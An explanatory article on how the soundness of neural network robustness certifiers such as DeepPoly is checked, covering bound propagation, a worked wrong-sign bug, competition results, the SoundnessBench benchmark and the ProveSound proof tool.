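# How the soundness of neural network certifiers is verified

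## What a neural network certifier does and what soundness means

A neural network certifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network's output stays correct for every input in a given region. Many papers call it a "verifier." The region is usually a small neighbourhood of one input, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by a slight change in brightness. The property to be proved is usually that the network assigns the same label to every input in the region. Interest in such proofs grew in the late 2010s, after researchers had found that trained networks can change their answer when the input changes too little for a person to notice, which is a problem in programs that read road signs or medical scans.

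A certifier is software, and it can contain mistakes in its design or code. Some mistakes cause it to report a proof for a network that does fail somewhere in the region, and competitions and tests have caught real tools doing this. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs reason to believe that the certifier is sound, meaning that every property it reports as proved is true.

### Networks and local robustness

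*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. In a feed-forward network, values pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs, with no loops. Each node, or neuron, typically multiplies each incoming value by a fixed weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The sum is an affine function of the incoming values. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Without the bend at zero, the stacked affine functions would amount to a single affine function. A network that sorts images into classes has one output neuron per class, and the label is the class with the highest output.

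Local robustness, as Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, define it, requires that all samples in the neighbourhood of a given input receive the same label. To write this out, let x₀ be an input whose correct class is k, let ε be the permitted change, and let Nₖ(x) be the network's output for class k on input x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

Nₖ(x) − Nⱼ(x) > 0 for every x within distance ε of x₀ and every other class j.

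For images, "within distance ε" usually means that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. The difference on the left is the margin of the correct class over class j. A counterexample is an input in the region for which some margin is zero or negative.

Running the network on many inputs from the region can disprove robustness but cannot prove it. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. If each pixel may take only two values, the region holds 2^784 images, or about 10^236. With real-valued pixels it holds infinitely many. Random sampling cannot come close to covering the region. If a network fails only where all 784 pixels lie in the upper half of their permitted ranges, a random sample finds a counterexample once in 2^784 tries.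 Attack programs that follow the network's gradient search much more effectively, but a counterexample may still exist when they find none.

### Carrying bounds through the network

The certifiers most relevant here start from a description of the whole input region, rather than testing individual inputs, and compute bounds on the values each neuron can take, one operation at a time. They use abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. An abstract transformer is the rule a certifier uses to compute bounds on an operation's output from bounds on its input. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others.

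Interval bounds are the simplest version, giving each neuron a lower and an upper bound on its value. If one neuron lies in [l, u] and another in [l′, u′], their sum lies in [l + l′, u + u′]. Multiplying by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends is enough. In an example from Albarghouthi, a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The sum lies in [2, 5], and applying ReLU leaves this interval unchanged.

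The certifier compares the classes' output intervals. If two classes have intervals [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], the second class scores higher for every input in the region and the proof is complete. If the intervals are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], they overlap and the check fails. The network may still be robust, because the overlap may consist entirely of values that the network never produces.

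Such spurious values are common because intervals don't record how two neurons depend on each other. For example, a network that computes x + (−x) always outputs 0, but for x in [0, 1], the interval rules add [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 1]. In a deep network, this extra width accumulates from layer to layer, often until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

### DeepPoly and back-substitution

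DeepPoly, a certifier that Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, tracks some of these dependencies. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation. Papers on checking certifiers tend to use it as their standard example.

For each neuron n, DeepPoly stores four bounds. Two are plain numbers, l and u, with l ≤ n ≤ u. The other two, L and U, are linear expressions in earlier neurons, with L ≤ n ≤ U. For an affine neuron both linear bounds are simply the neuron's own formula, so nothing is lost. For h = ReLU(x) the rule has three cases, depending on the numeric bounds of x:

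- If l ≥ 0, the input is never negative and h equals x.
- If u ≤ 0, the input is never positive and h equals 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU has its bend inside the range, and no single straight line describes it.

In the third case, DeepPoly encloses the graph between two lines. The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the graph, U = u(x − l)/(u − l). Both 0 and x are valid lower lines, and DeepPoly uses whichever encloses the smaller area. Keeping both would be more precise, but an expression with p positive coefficients would then have 2^p candidate lower bounds after one round of substitution.

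DeepPoly uses the linear bounds in a procedure called back-substitution. To compute a lower bound on an expression c₀ + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …, it replaces each neuron with its lower bound L if the coefficient is positive and with its upper bound U if the coefficient is negative, since a negative term is smallest when the neuron is largest. It repeats this layer by layer towards the input until only input variables remain, then inserts their numeric ranges. If each input may differ from its value in x₀ by at most ε, this last step amounts to evaluating the linear expression at x₀ and subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives this formula, along with formulas for other kinds of distance. DeepPoly computes upper bounds the same way, with the roles of L and U exchanged.

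*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy, approximate way of solving a linear program, and as the main bottleneck of the analysis. Back-substitution is unrelated to back-propagation, the procedure for training networks.

Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly with a small network that shows the gain over interval bounds. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, applies ReLU to get x₅ and x₆, and passes on x₇ = x₅ + x₆. With intervals, x₃ and x₄ lie in [−2, 2], so x₅ and x₆ lie in [0, 2] and x₇ in [0, 4]. DeepPoly's upper lines are x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1, which give x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2. Substituting for x₃ and x₄ cancels x₂ and leaves x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The true maximum is 2, so DeepPoly's bound is too high by 1 and the interval bound by 2.

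The same effect determines the final answer for this network. Its two outputs have numeric bounds [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these as intervals only shows that the margin is at least −1, which is not enough to prove robustness. DeepPoly instead treats the difference of the outputs as one more neuron and back-substitutes it as a whole, which gives a lower bound of 1. This is above zero, so the network is robust on the region.

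### Soundness and completeness

All of this is worth something only if each rule really produces bounds that hold. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, state the requirement for a single abstract transformer. (DNN stands for deep neural network. The first author is Avaljot Singh; Gagandeep Singh, who led the DeepPoly paper, is a co-author.) Let f be an operation in the network and f♯ the certifier's transformer for it. Let a stand for the bounds that the certifier holds before the operation, and let γ(a) be the set of all neuron values that satisfy those bounds. Then f♯ is sound with respect to f if, for every a and every set c of actual values,

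c ⊆ γ(a) implies f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

This means that if the bounds are true before the operation, the new bounds are true after it. The definition covers every a, and therefore every combination of bounds that might occur in any network. It does not require the bounds to be tight, so a transformer that always returned "somewhere between minus infinity and infinity" would be sound.

If each transformer is sound, the whole analysis is sound, as *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explains. The input bounds are true because they describe the input region, and a sound transformer given true bounds produces true bounds. The final bound on the margin is therefore also true, and if it is above zero, no counterexample exists. But if even one transformer is unsound, the bounds computed after it are no longer justified.

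Researchers traditionally prove soundness on paper, and the proof for ReLU is short. The upper line must satisfy ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) whenever l ≤ x ≤ u and l < 0 < u. For negative x, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0, since x ≥ l. For x ≥ 0, the inequality becomes x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l). Cancelling xu on both sides leaves −lx ≤ −lu, which is equivalent to x ≤ u because −l is positive. Singh and colleagues prove this and the corresponding statements for DeepPoly's other operations. Other rules need longer arguments, and ProveSound, the program that the 2025 paper introduces, uses an automatic solver to check such conditions instead.

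A certifier is complete if it can prove every property that is true. It can be sound without being complete, as when it always answers "unknown", or complete without being sound, as when it always answers "proved". DeepPoly is sound, at least in theory, but not complete. In the example network, x₇ never exceeds 2, but DeepPoly's bound is 3, so it cannot prove that x₇ stays below 2.5. Complete methods translate the entire network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it exactly, which takes far more computation as networks grow. Albarghouthi calls these constraint-based methods "complete verification" and methods based on abstract interpretation "approximate verification". By 2021, approximate methods had handled networks of up to a million neurons.

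Incompleteness can make a certifier inconvenient and time-consuming to use, but it doesn't lead anyone to believe anything false. When a certifier returns "unknown", it makes no claim about the network. The user can then run a more precise certifier, search for a counterexample, or retrain the network so that its bounds are tighter. The user can also split the region into pieces and certify each one, as Singh and colleagues did with ranges of rotation angles because the bounds for the full range were too loose. A good network may still go uncertified, which is a real loss to whoever built it.

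A false certificate, which reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists, does more damage than a failure to prove a true property, because the user then has no reason to test further or keep a safeguard in place. It is also hard to notice. If a tool reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A "proved" result comes with no such input, and checking it means redoing an argument about infinitely many cases. Designers of certifiers therefore give up completeness readily but treat a loss of soundness as a bug.

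Even a true certificate covers only the stated property over the stated region. It guarantees nothing about a larger ε or about kinds of distortion outside the specification.

### How one wrong sign produces a false certificate

A network with one hidden neuron can show how small an error is enough to make a certifier unsound. The input x lies within distance 2 of x₀ = 1, so between −1 and 3. The hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(x). The output for the correct class is always 2 and the output for the other class is h, so the margin is 2 − h. At x₀ the margin is 1, so the network classifies x₀ correctly. At x = 3 the margin is 2 − 3 = −1. The network is therefore not robust on this region. Every x from 2 to 3 is a counterexample, and these points make up a quarter of the region.

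Here l = −1 and u = 3, so DeepPoly's third case applies, and the upper line is 3(x + 1)/4 = 0.75x + 0.75. Because h has a negative coefficient in the margin, back-substitution replaces h with this upper line. The margin is then at least 2 − (0.75x + 0.75) = 1.25 − 0.75x, whose smallest value on the region is −1, at x = 3. Since this bound is negative, the certifier does not certify the region, which is the correct result.

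Now suppose the constant has the wrong sign, which is an easy mistake to make. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024), a language for writing a certifier's rules, gives the upper line as ux/(u − l) − ul/(u − l). Since l is negative, the second term subtracts a negative number and contributes +0.75. Writing a plus instead of a minus between the two terms gives −0.75.

| | Correct rule | Wrong sign |
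|---|---|---|
| Upper line for h | 0.75x + 0.75 | 0.75x − 0.75 |
| Resulting lower bound on the margin | 1.25 − 0.75x | 2.75 − 0.75x |
| Its smallest value for x in [−1, 3] | −1 | 0.5 |
| Answer | unknown | certified |

With the wrong sign, the certifier computes a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin and reports that the network is robust, although the network fails on a quarter of the region. The faulty "upper" line lies below ReLU by at least 0.75 at every point of the range. The error is not visible in the output, because the program runs normally and returns a plausible number.

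The same faulty certifier would often be right. If the input ranged over [0.5, 3], the neuron would fall under the first case and the faulty formula would not be used. If the correct class had a constant output of 5 instead of 2, the correct rule would give a margin of at least 2 and the faulty one 3.5, and both would correctly certify the network as robust. An unsound certifier can thus give many correct answers. ConstraintFlow tested whether automatic checking finds unsound rules by planting bugs, including changes as small as this one, such as a plus turned into a minus.

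### Where soundness can fail

A proof that DeepPoly's ReLU rule is sound would rule out the wrong sign in the rule. Which other errors it would rule out depends on what the proof is about. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. For neural network certifiers, soundness can fail in four places, and a method that checks one of them usually leaves the others in its trusted base.

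The first kind of mistake is in the mathematical rule, which everything else builds on. The formula for an abstract transformer may be false for some inputs, as in the example. Pen-and-paper proofs address this, but the author and the reviewers may overlook the same gap. Singh and colleagues add that such proofs require so much expertise that only a small group of people develops certifiers.

A programmer can also introduce the wrong sign when coding a correct formula. This does the same harm, and no proof about the formula will reveal it. The code is also much longer than the formulas. Singh and colleagues fit a specification of DeepPoly into 13 lines of ConstraintFlow, while the existing implementation takes thousands of lines of intricate C. The widely used libraries (auto_LiRPA, ELINA and ERAN) are large programs in general-purpose languages, and they use features such as pointer arithmetic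 that make it very difficult to prove anything about them directly.

The proofs above assume real numbers, but a certifier computes with rounded ones. Even if its code has no bugs, rounding can put a computed bound slightly on the wrong side of the true value unless the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

The last gap lies outside the certifier, between the network it analyzes and the network in use. Definitions like Albarghouthi's treat the network as a function on real numbers, and a certificate applies to that function. The network in use runs on particular hardware and software, which round at every step. If the proved margin is tiny, rounding can make the deployed network assign a different label to an input in the certified region, even when the rule, the code and the certifier's arithmetic are all correct.

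## False certificates found in competitions and tests

One way to test a certifier's soundness is to run it on many networks and look for wrong answers. Much of the public evidence from such tests comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The competition mainly compares how many problems each tool can solve within a time limit, but the organisers have to decide which answers are right in order to award points, so each edition also produces a count of wrong answers.

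### How the competition judges an answer

An instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on rented machines of equal cost. For each instance, a tool can report a proof or a counterexample, or give up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current scoring: a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, giving up earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so a tool should give up unless its answer is at least 94% likely to be right.

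For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof for the same instance has issued a false certificate. If it doesn't, the organisers penalise the tool that supplied the input. They count a reported proof as correct unless a valid counterexample contradicts it.

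Running the network on an input usually settles whether that input breaks the property. However, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports inputs that broke the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines round differently. The paper gives two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property in the organisers' own run, while in the second it also counted if it came within a millionth of doing so.

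The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly inside the region. With a tolerance, one tool could correctly prove the property on the original region while another correctly found a counterexample just outside it. A counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if its output also violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses points.

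### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The table gives each tool's number of wrong answers in the main part of the competition, which consists of the benchmarks (sets of related instances) that at least half of the participants voted to include. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
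| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bright, n2v, Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |

The organisers' counts of wrong answers include both proofs that a counterexample contradicts and counterexamples that are missing or invalid, but only the first kind of error makes a certifier unsound. Most of the 955 wrong answers from Agate, an early version of a tool by David Shriver, are probably of the second kind. The organisers credited Agate with 254 proofs and no counterexamples, and Shriver attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

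SobolBox samples the region, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports a proof if none of them breaks the property. Its author describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Its false certificates are a known consequence of this method, so they are not evidence of programming errors.

The two kinds of error can be partly separated for 2025. When the organisers allowed the small tolerance, NeuralSAT's wrong answers rose from 5 to 17. Its credited proofs fell by 12, from 1,382 to 1,370, and its credited counterexamples stayed at 1,055. For every tool, the rise in wrong answers equalled the fall in credited proofs, so all the added wrong answers were reported proofs. They are weak evidence of unsoundness, because the counterexamples against them violate the property only when the tolerance is allowed, and a certifier that proved the exact property would have been right.

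The higher numbers for 2026 are harder to interpret. The safeNLP benchmark, which has 1,080 instances on small networks that classify sentences, accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of nnenum's 58. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the instances correctly but scored −3,270 points on the benchmark. Some of these penalties may come from the stricter check on inputs, because a tool can now lose points for a counterexample that lies outside the input region by only a rounding error.

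α,β-CROWN won both editions. It computes linear bounds much as DeepPoly does, adjusts them to be as tight as possible, and splits the problem into smaller ones where the bounds are still too loose. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances with one wrong answer.

### Proofs that nobody can contradict

A certifier loses points for a false certificate only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. Marabou, one of the longer-established certifiers, reported a proof for every instance, and no participant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers later found Marabou's result unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

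The α,β-CROWN team built that benchmark in a way that made such an error difficult to expose. They started from pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and allowed each colour value to change by 1/255. They then discarded every instance for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and every instance that a basic bound computation could prove. This left 100 difficult instances for each of two networks. The filtering is useful for measuring how much a certifier can prove, but it removes nearly all the cases in which a false certificate would show. The benchmark's description in the competition reports now includes a warning that it may not reveal soundness problems. For another image benchmark, the same team kept some instances with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help catch unsound tools.

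The vision transformer benchmark was still in the competition in 2026, and its results resembled the earlier ones. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, and no other tool more than 70. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Because each tool's score is a percentage of the best result, this lowered every other tool's score on the benchmark.

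ACT's results may be correct, but its lead on the transformers is surprising because on another image benchmark it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The competition's rules provide no way to determine whether they are correct. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to submit their proofs in a form that others can check.

The competition also misses bugs because many certifiers run a quick attack before they start on a proof. If the attack finds a counterexample, the tool reports it and stops without running the code that computes bounds. A bug in that code therefore stays hidden on the instances where other tools could most easily have exposed it. The certifier with the wrong sign, for example, would find a counterexample with a few random samples and give the right answer without using its wrong formula.

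### Networks with known answers

Testing the bound computation itself requires instances whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed such a benchmark, SAT ReLU, to the competition. He generated 100 random logical formulas, half with a solution and half without, and translated each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the formula, and the second rises above 0 if any input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample to the property exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In 2026, four tools (α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck) got all 100 right. CORA gave one wrong answer, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave 14.

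These networks have an unusual, artificial structure, and an attack can find many of the counterexamples. SobolBox, which only samples and searches, found 49 of the 50. Zhou and colleagues trained networks made of ordinary layers to have counterexamples that attacks would miss.

Each input in the benchmark consists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, and is assigned to one of two classes at random with equal probability. Each network has 20 such inputs, each surrounded by a region of radius ε, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the regions, a point c is chosen to become the counterexample. Every coordinate of c differs from the centre's by at least 0.98ε, so c is close to a corner of the region. The other ten regions get no counterexample, so that developers cannot assume that every property in the benchmark is false.

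The training then pursues two objectives that pull against each other. The first is to make the network misclassify each c. With k as the correct class and j as the wrong one, the loss for a single counterexample is

max(0, Nₖ(c) − Nⱼ(c) + λ), with λ = 0.01.

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it does not push the lead any higher. The usual classification loss would keep increasing it. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find and the second objective harder to reach.

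Adversarial training serves the second objective, which is to make the network classify everything else in the regions correctly. In each round, an attack searches every region for the input on which the network does worst, and training then corrects the network on that input. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point, moves step by step in the direction that most damages the correct answer, and returns to the region whenever it steps outside.

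This procedure failed on its own. Correcting the network on the newest input tended to undo the corrections from earlier rounds, because the planted counterexamples continually worked against those corrections. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a sliding window of the 300 most recent attack results for each region and train the network on all of them together.

Both additions were necessary. The researchers trained one type of convolutional network in four settings, five times each, and counted how many of the ten counterexamples remained hidden. With both additions, an average of 5.8 to 10 remained hidden, depending on the setting. Without the cap on the lead, the average was at most 1.2. With a window of only one or ten rounds, it was zero in every setting.

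After training, Zhou and colleagues attack every region again, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. They discard a planted counterexample if any of these attacks succeeds in its region. The December 2025 version has 26 networks of nine designs, so the researchers planted 260 counterexamples. The networks misclassified all 260, and 206 remained after the filtering. These are spread unevenly across the networks, and one network has none.

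The hidden counterexamples lie in very small pockets of misclassified inputs. In two networks examined more closely, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 in regions with a radius of 0.5 for one network, and 0.00073 in regions with a radius of 0.2 for the other.

### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four certifiers on the benchmark with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They included both the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou because only the older one supports vision transformers. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes each, one that splits a problem by its inputs and one that splits it by its neurons. Any reported proof on a region with a planted counterexample is a false certificate, even if no other tool finds the counterexample.

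Three of the tools issued false certificates. The table shows how many each tool issued for each network, out of the number of hidden counterexamples in that network. Where a tool's two modes gave different results, the table shows a range.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 6–9 | 3–9 | 0 |
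| Tanh activation, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On the remaining networks no tool reported a false proof, and PyRAT and Marabou 2024 reported none anywhere.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It mishandled average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across an image and replace the values in each window with their average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlapped. This was not true of the networks in SoundnessBench, so without warning the library returned bounds that did not hold for them. Zhou and colleagues passed their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the mistake, and both certifiers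 have adopted the correction.

This case also shows that agreement between tools, one of the competition's safeguards, can fail to confirm a proof. Two tools from different universities reported false certificates for the same instances because they relied on the same faulty code.

The cause of Marabou's errors is less clear. Its developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program it uses for some subproblems, but nobody has found the specific fault. The false proofs for vision transformers confirm, on instances with known counterexamples, what went wrong in 2023. It is not known whether the fault remains. Marabou 2024 issued no false certificates for the tanh network, but it also proved none of the properties on the tanh networks' ordinary regions, so this result is little evidence that the fault is gone.

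The two bugs were in the code and in its connection to another program, not in a published formula. Average pooling is an affine operation with bounds that are easy to derive, so a pen-and-paper proof of the rule would have succeeded. Running the entire tool let the tests expose both bugs.

### SoundnessBench in the competition

Some of the researchers behind SoundnessBench also develop α,β-CROWN, including Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team. The team submitted a version of the benchmark to VNN-COMP 2025. The benchmark revealed a bug in α,β-CROWN, so there is little sign that the researchers favored their own tool. But having supplied the benchmark, the team knew more about it than its competitors did.

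The competition version is separate from the 26 small networks. In 2025 it used one larger network with about 1.7 million parameters, and every instance had a counterexample. According to its description, any reported proof probably indicates a bug. However, the organisers did not use these known answers for judging, so a tool lost points for a false proof only if another tool found the counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues list the use of known answers as an idea for future editions. Under the strict rule, the overall count for 2025, which includes this benchmark, has no wrong answers for α,β-CROWN, nnenum, NNV or PyRAT, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because false proofs may have gone undetected.

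The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and this time some of the properties are true. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, with one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39 and proved 14, with no wrong answers. Because of its one error, α,β-CROWN scored 440 points to Vibecheck's 530, despite solving six more instances. NeuralSAT had 13 counterexamples, 14 proofs and eight wrong answers, and scored −930 points. PyRAT and CORA each proved 14 properties and made no errors. As elsewhere in the competition, the penalties do not distinguish false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

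The leading tools now find most of these counterexamples. A tool that finds a counterexample has no chance to report a false proof, so the benchmark has become less useful as a test of soundness. Zhou and colleagues expected this to happen as attacks improved, and they recommend retraining the networks against each new attack.

### From a wrong answer to the bug

A false certificate shows that a tool contains an error, but not where. The network that triggers it may have thousands of neurons, and the certifier may carry out millions of operations before it answers. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) adapts a software engineering technique called delta debugging, which repeatedly simplifies the input that causes a failure, keeping each change only if the failure still occurs, until the input can't be simplified further.

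DelBugV applies this to a network and its property. After each simplification it must check whether the faulty certifier is still wrong, which normally requires a second certifier that gives the right answer, though in some cases the faulty one is enough. Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on four certifiers that had given wrong answers in the 2021 competition. It simplified many of the instances that caused these errors, some by as much as 99%. A developer can follow a calculation on a handful of neurons by hand, as with the one-neuron network and its wrong sign. But DelBugV has to start from a known failure, so it depends on competitions and benchmarks to find one.

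Another kind of test checks the intermediate bounds as well as the final answer. ACT includes a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the actual values with the certifier's bounds. With the wrong sign, for example, the certifier computes an upper bound of 1.5 for the hidden neuron. Running the network on x = 2 gives the neuron a value of 2, which exposes the error even if the final answer is right. The check detects an error only if a sample produces a value outside the faulty bounds, so it can miss errors that make the bounds slightly too tight.

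### What a clean record is worth

A single false certificate proves that a tool is unsound, but a tool that passes every test may still issue a false certificate for the next network. Passing the tests is stronger evidence of soundness if the tests were likely to reveal any bug that existed.

Zhou and colleagues inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to measure how large a bug must be before SoundnessBench exposes it. They tested four networks. In one experiment, the tools shrank the input region and all intermediate bounds by a fixed fraction. The first false certificate appeared only when that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. In another, the tools skipped a random share of the subproblems into which they had split the region, leaving parts of it unchecked. The first false certificate appeared when that share reached 38% to 45%, so a certifier that skipped a third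 of its subproblems would have passed on all four networks.

The likely reason is that the tools are incomplete. The planted counterexamples lie within 2% of the region's edge in every coordinate, so shrinking the region by 5% excludes them. But the remaining bounds are still too loose for a proof, so the tool returns "unknown". Imprecision can therefore hide a certifier's unsoundness, and the bug may appear only when someone makes the tool more precise or runs it on an easier network.

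Several of the good results on the benchmark have the same problem. PyRAT reported no false proofs for the average-pooling networks, but it also proved none of the ordinary properties, so it produced no proofs that could have been wrong. The same is true of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the tanh networks and the vision transformers.

Zhou and colleagues chose small networks and random data partly because larger networks would have produced even more unknown answers. They compare their approach to testing software with simple artificial inputs, which often exposes bugs that realistic inputs miss. The comparison is fair for finding bugs, but the benchmark will not reveal errors that depend on network size or on a type of layer it does not contain. The average-pooling mistake was in the 2024 competition version of α,β-CROWN and was discovered because someone happened to include a layer with overlapping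 windows.

Developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 instances in the main part of the competition without a wrong answer, including all 100 of the SAT ReLU problems. A gross error in how it handles common layers would probably have shown up in so many instances. But the result is no evidence that Vibecheck is sound for layers or settings that the benchmarks don't test.

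## How ProveSound proves a certifier's rules for any network

A proof about a certifier's rules can cover every network the certifier could handle, while tests reveal errors only on the networks that someone runs. ProveSound, which Singh and colleagues presented in 2025, finds such proofs automatically. The user writes the certifier's rules as a short specification, and ProveSound translates the soundness of each rule into a logical formula for Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of numbers makes a formula true.

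The proof is about the specification, so it would not have caught the average-pooling mistake in auto_LiRPA's code.

### A claim about all networks

A certifier takes a network as part of its input, so it is sound only if its bounds hold for every network a user might give it. For one fixed architecture, this would be easy to state. One could use an unknown for each weight and each neuron's value, run the certifier on these unknowns, and ask a solver whether the resulting bounds always hold. But the answer would apply only to that architecture, because a certifier goes through different steps on different architectures. For example, a proof for a plain stack of layers does not carry over to a residual network, where some connections skip layers.

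Singh and colleagues reject the idea of covering all architectures with one very large network, in which every neuron connects to every later one and a weight of zero stands for a missing connection. A modest network of 10,000 neurons would need around 100 million connections, making the formula too large for any current solver. The proof would also not cover a network with 10,001 neurons.

Linear bounds make the problem harder because they can link neurons in ways that the architecture does not show. A certifier like DeepPoly may store the bound n ≥ 5n₁ + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ can be anywhere in the network, not just direct inputs of n. These links appear only as the certifier runs. The certifier also never gives n₁ and n₂ single values, so they are unknowns in its calculations. A proof therefore has to represent the certifier's unknowns by the solver's unknowns, and Singh and colleagues had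 to show that this is legitimate.

When a certifier applies a rule, it computes new bounds for one neuron using information about only a few others. ProveSound therefore represents only these neurons instead of building a whole network, and it makes no assumptions about the rest.

### Writing a certifier in ConstraintFlow

ProveSound reads specifications written in ConstraintFlow, a language that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2024 through examples, together with a first version of the automatic checking. The 2025 paper added a grammar, a type system, and an exact definition of what each construct computes. This definition is needed to state precisely what it means for a rule to be sound and to prove that the checking procedure is correct.

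A specification begins with the shape, which lists the bounds that the certifier keeps for each neuron and states what they mean. In DeepPoly's case these are l, u, L and U. Writing "curr" for the neuron under consideration, the shape states that

curr[l] ≤ curr ≤ curr[u] and curr[L] ≤ curr ≤ curr[U].

These constraints are what ProveSound has to prove for every new set of bounds. The user therefore decides what counts as a correct bound.

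Other certifiers need other shapes. DeepZ, for example, describes a neuron by an expression such as 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.2ε₂, where each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. ConstraintFlow has a separate type for these expressions and a constraint requiring that some choice of the ε's makes the expression equal to the neuron's value. This puts a "there exists" inside a statement about all values, which makes some of the solver's checks harder.

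After the shape comes a transformer for each operation. It gives a formula for every member of the new shape, using "prev" for the operation's input, or for the list of inputs if there are several. The ReLU rule for DeepPoly takes only a few lines. The version below adds comments and rearranges the last formula so that it matches the chord given earlier:

```
Relu ->
  prev[l] >= 0 ? (prev[l], prev[u], prev, prev)   // never negative
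: prev[u] <= 0 ? (0, 0, 0, 0)                     // never positive
: (0, prev[u], 0,                                 // bend inside the range
   prev[u] * (prev - prev[l]) / (prev[u] - prev[l]))
```

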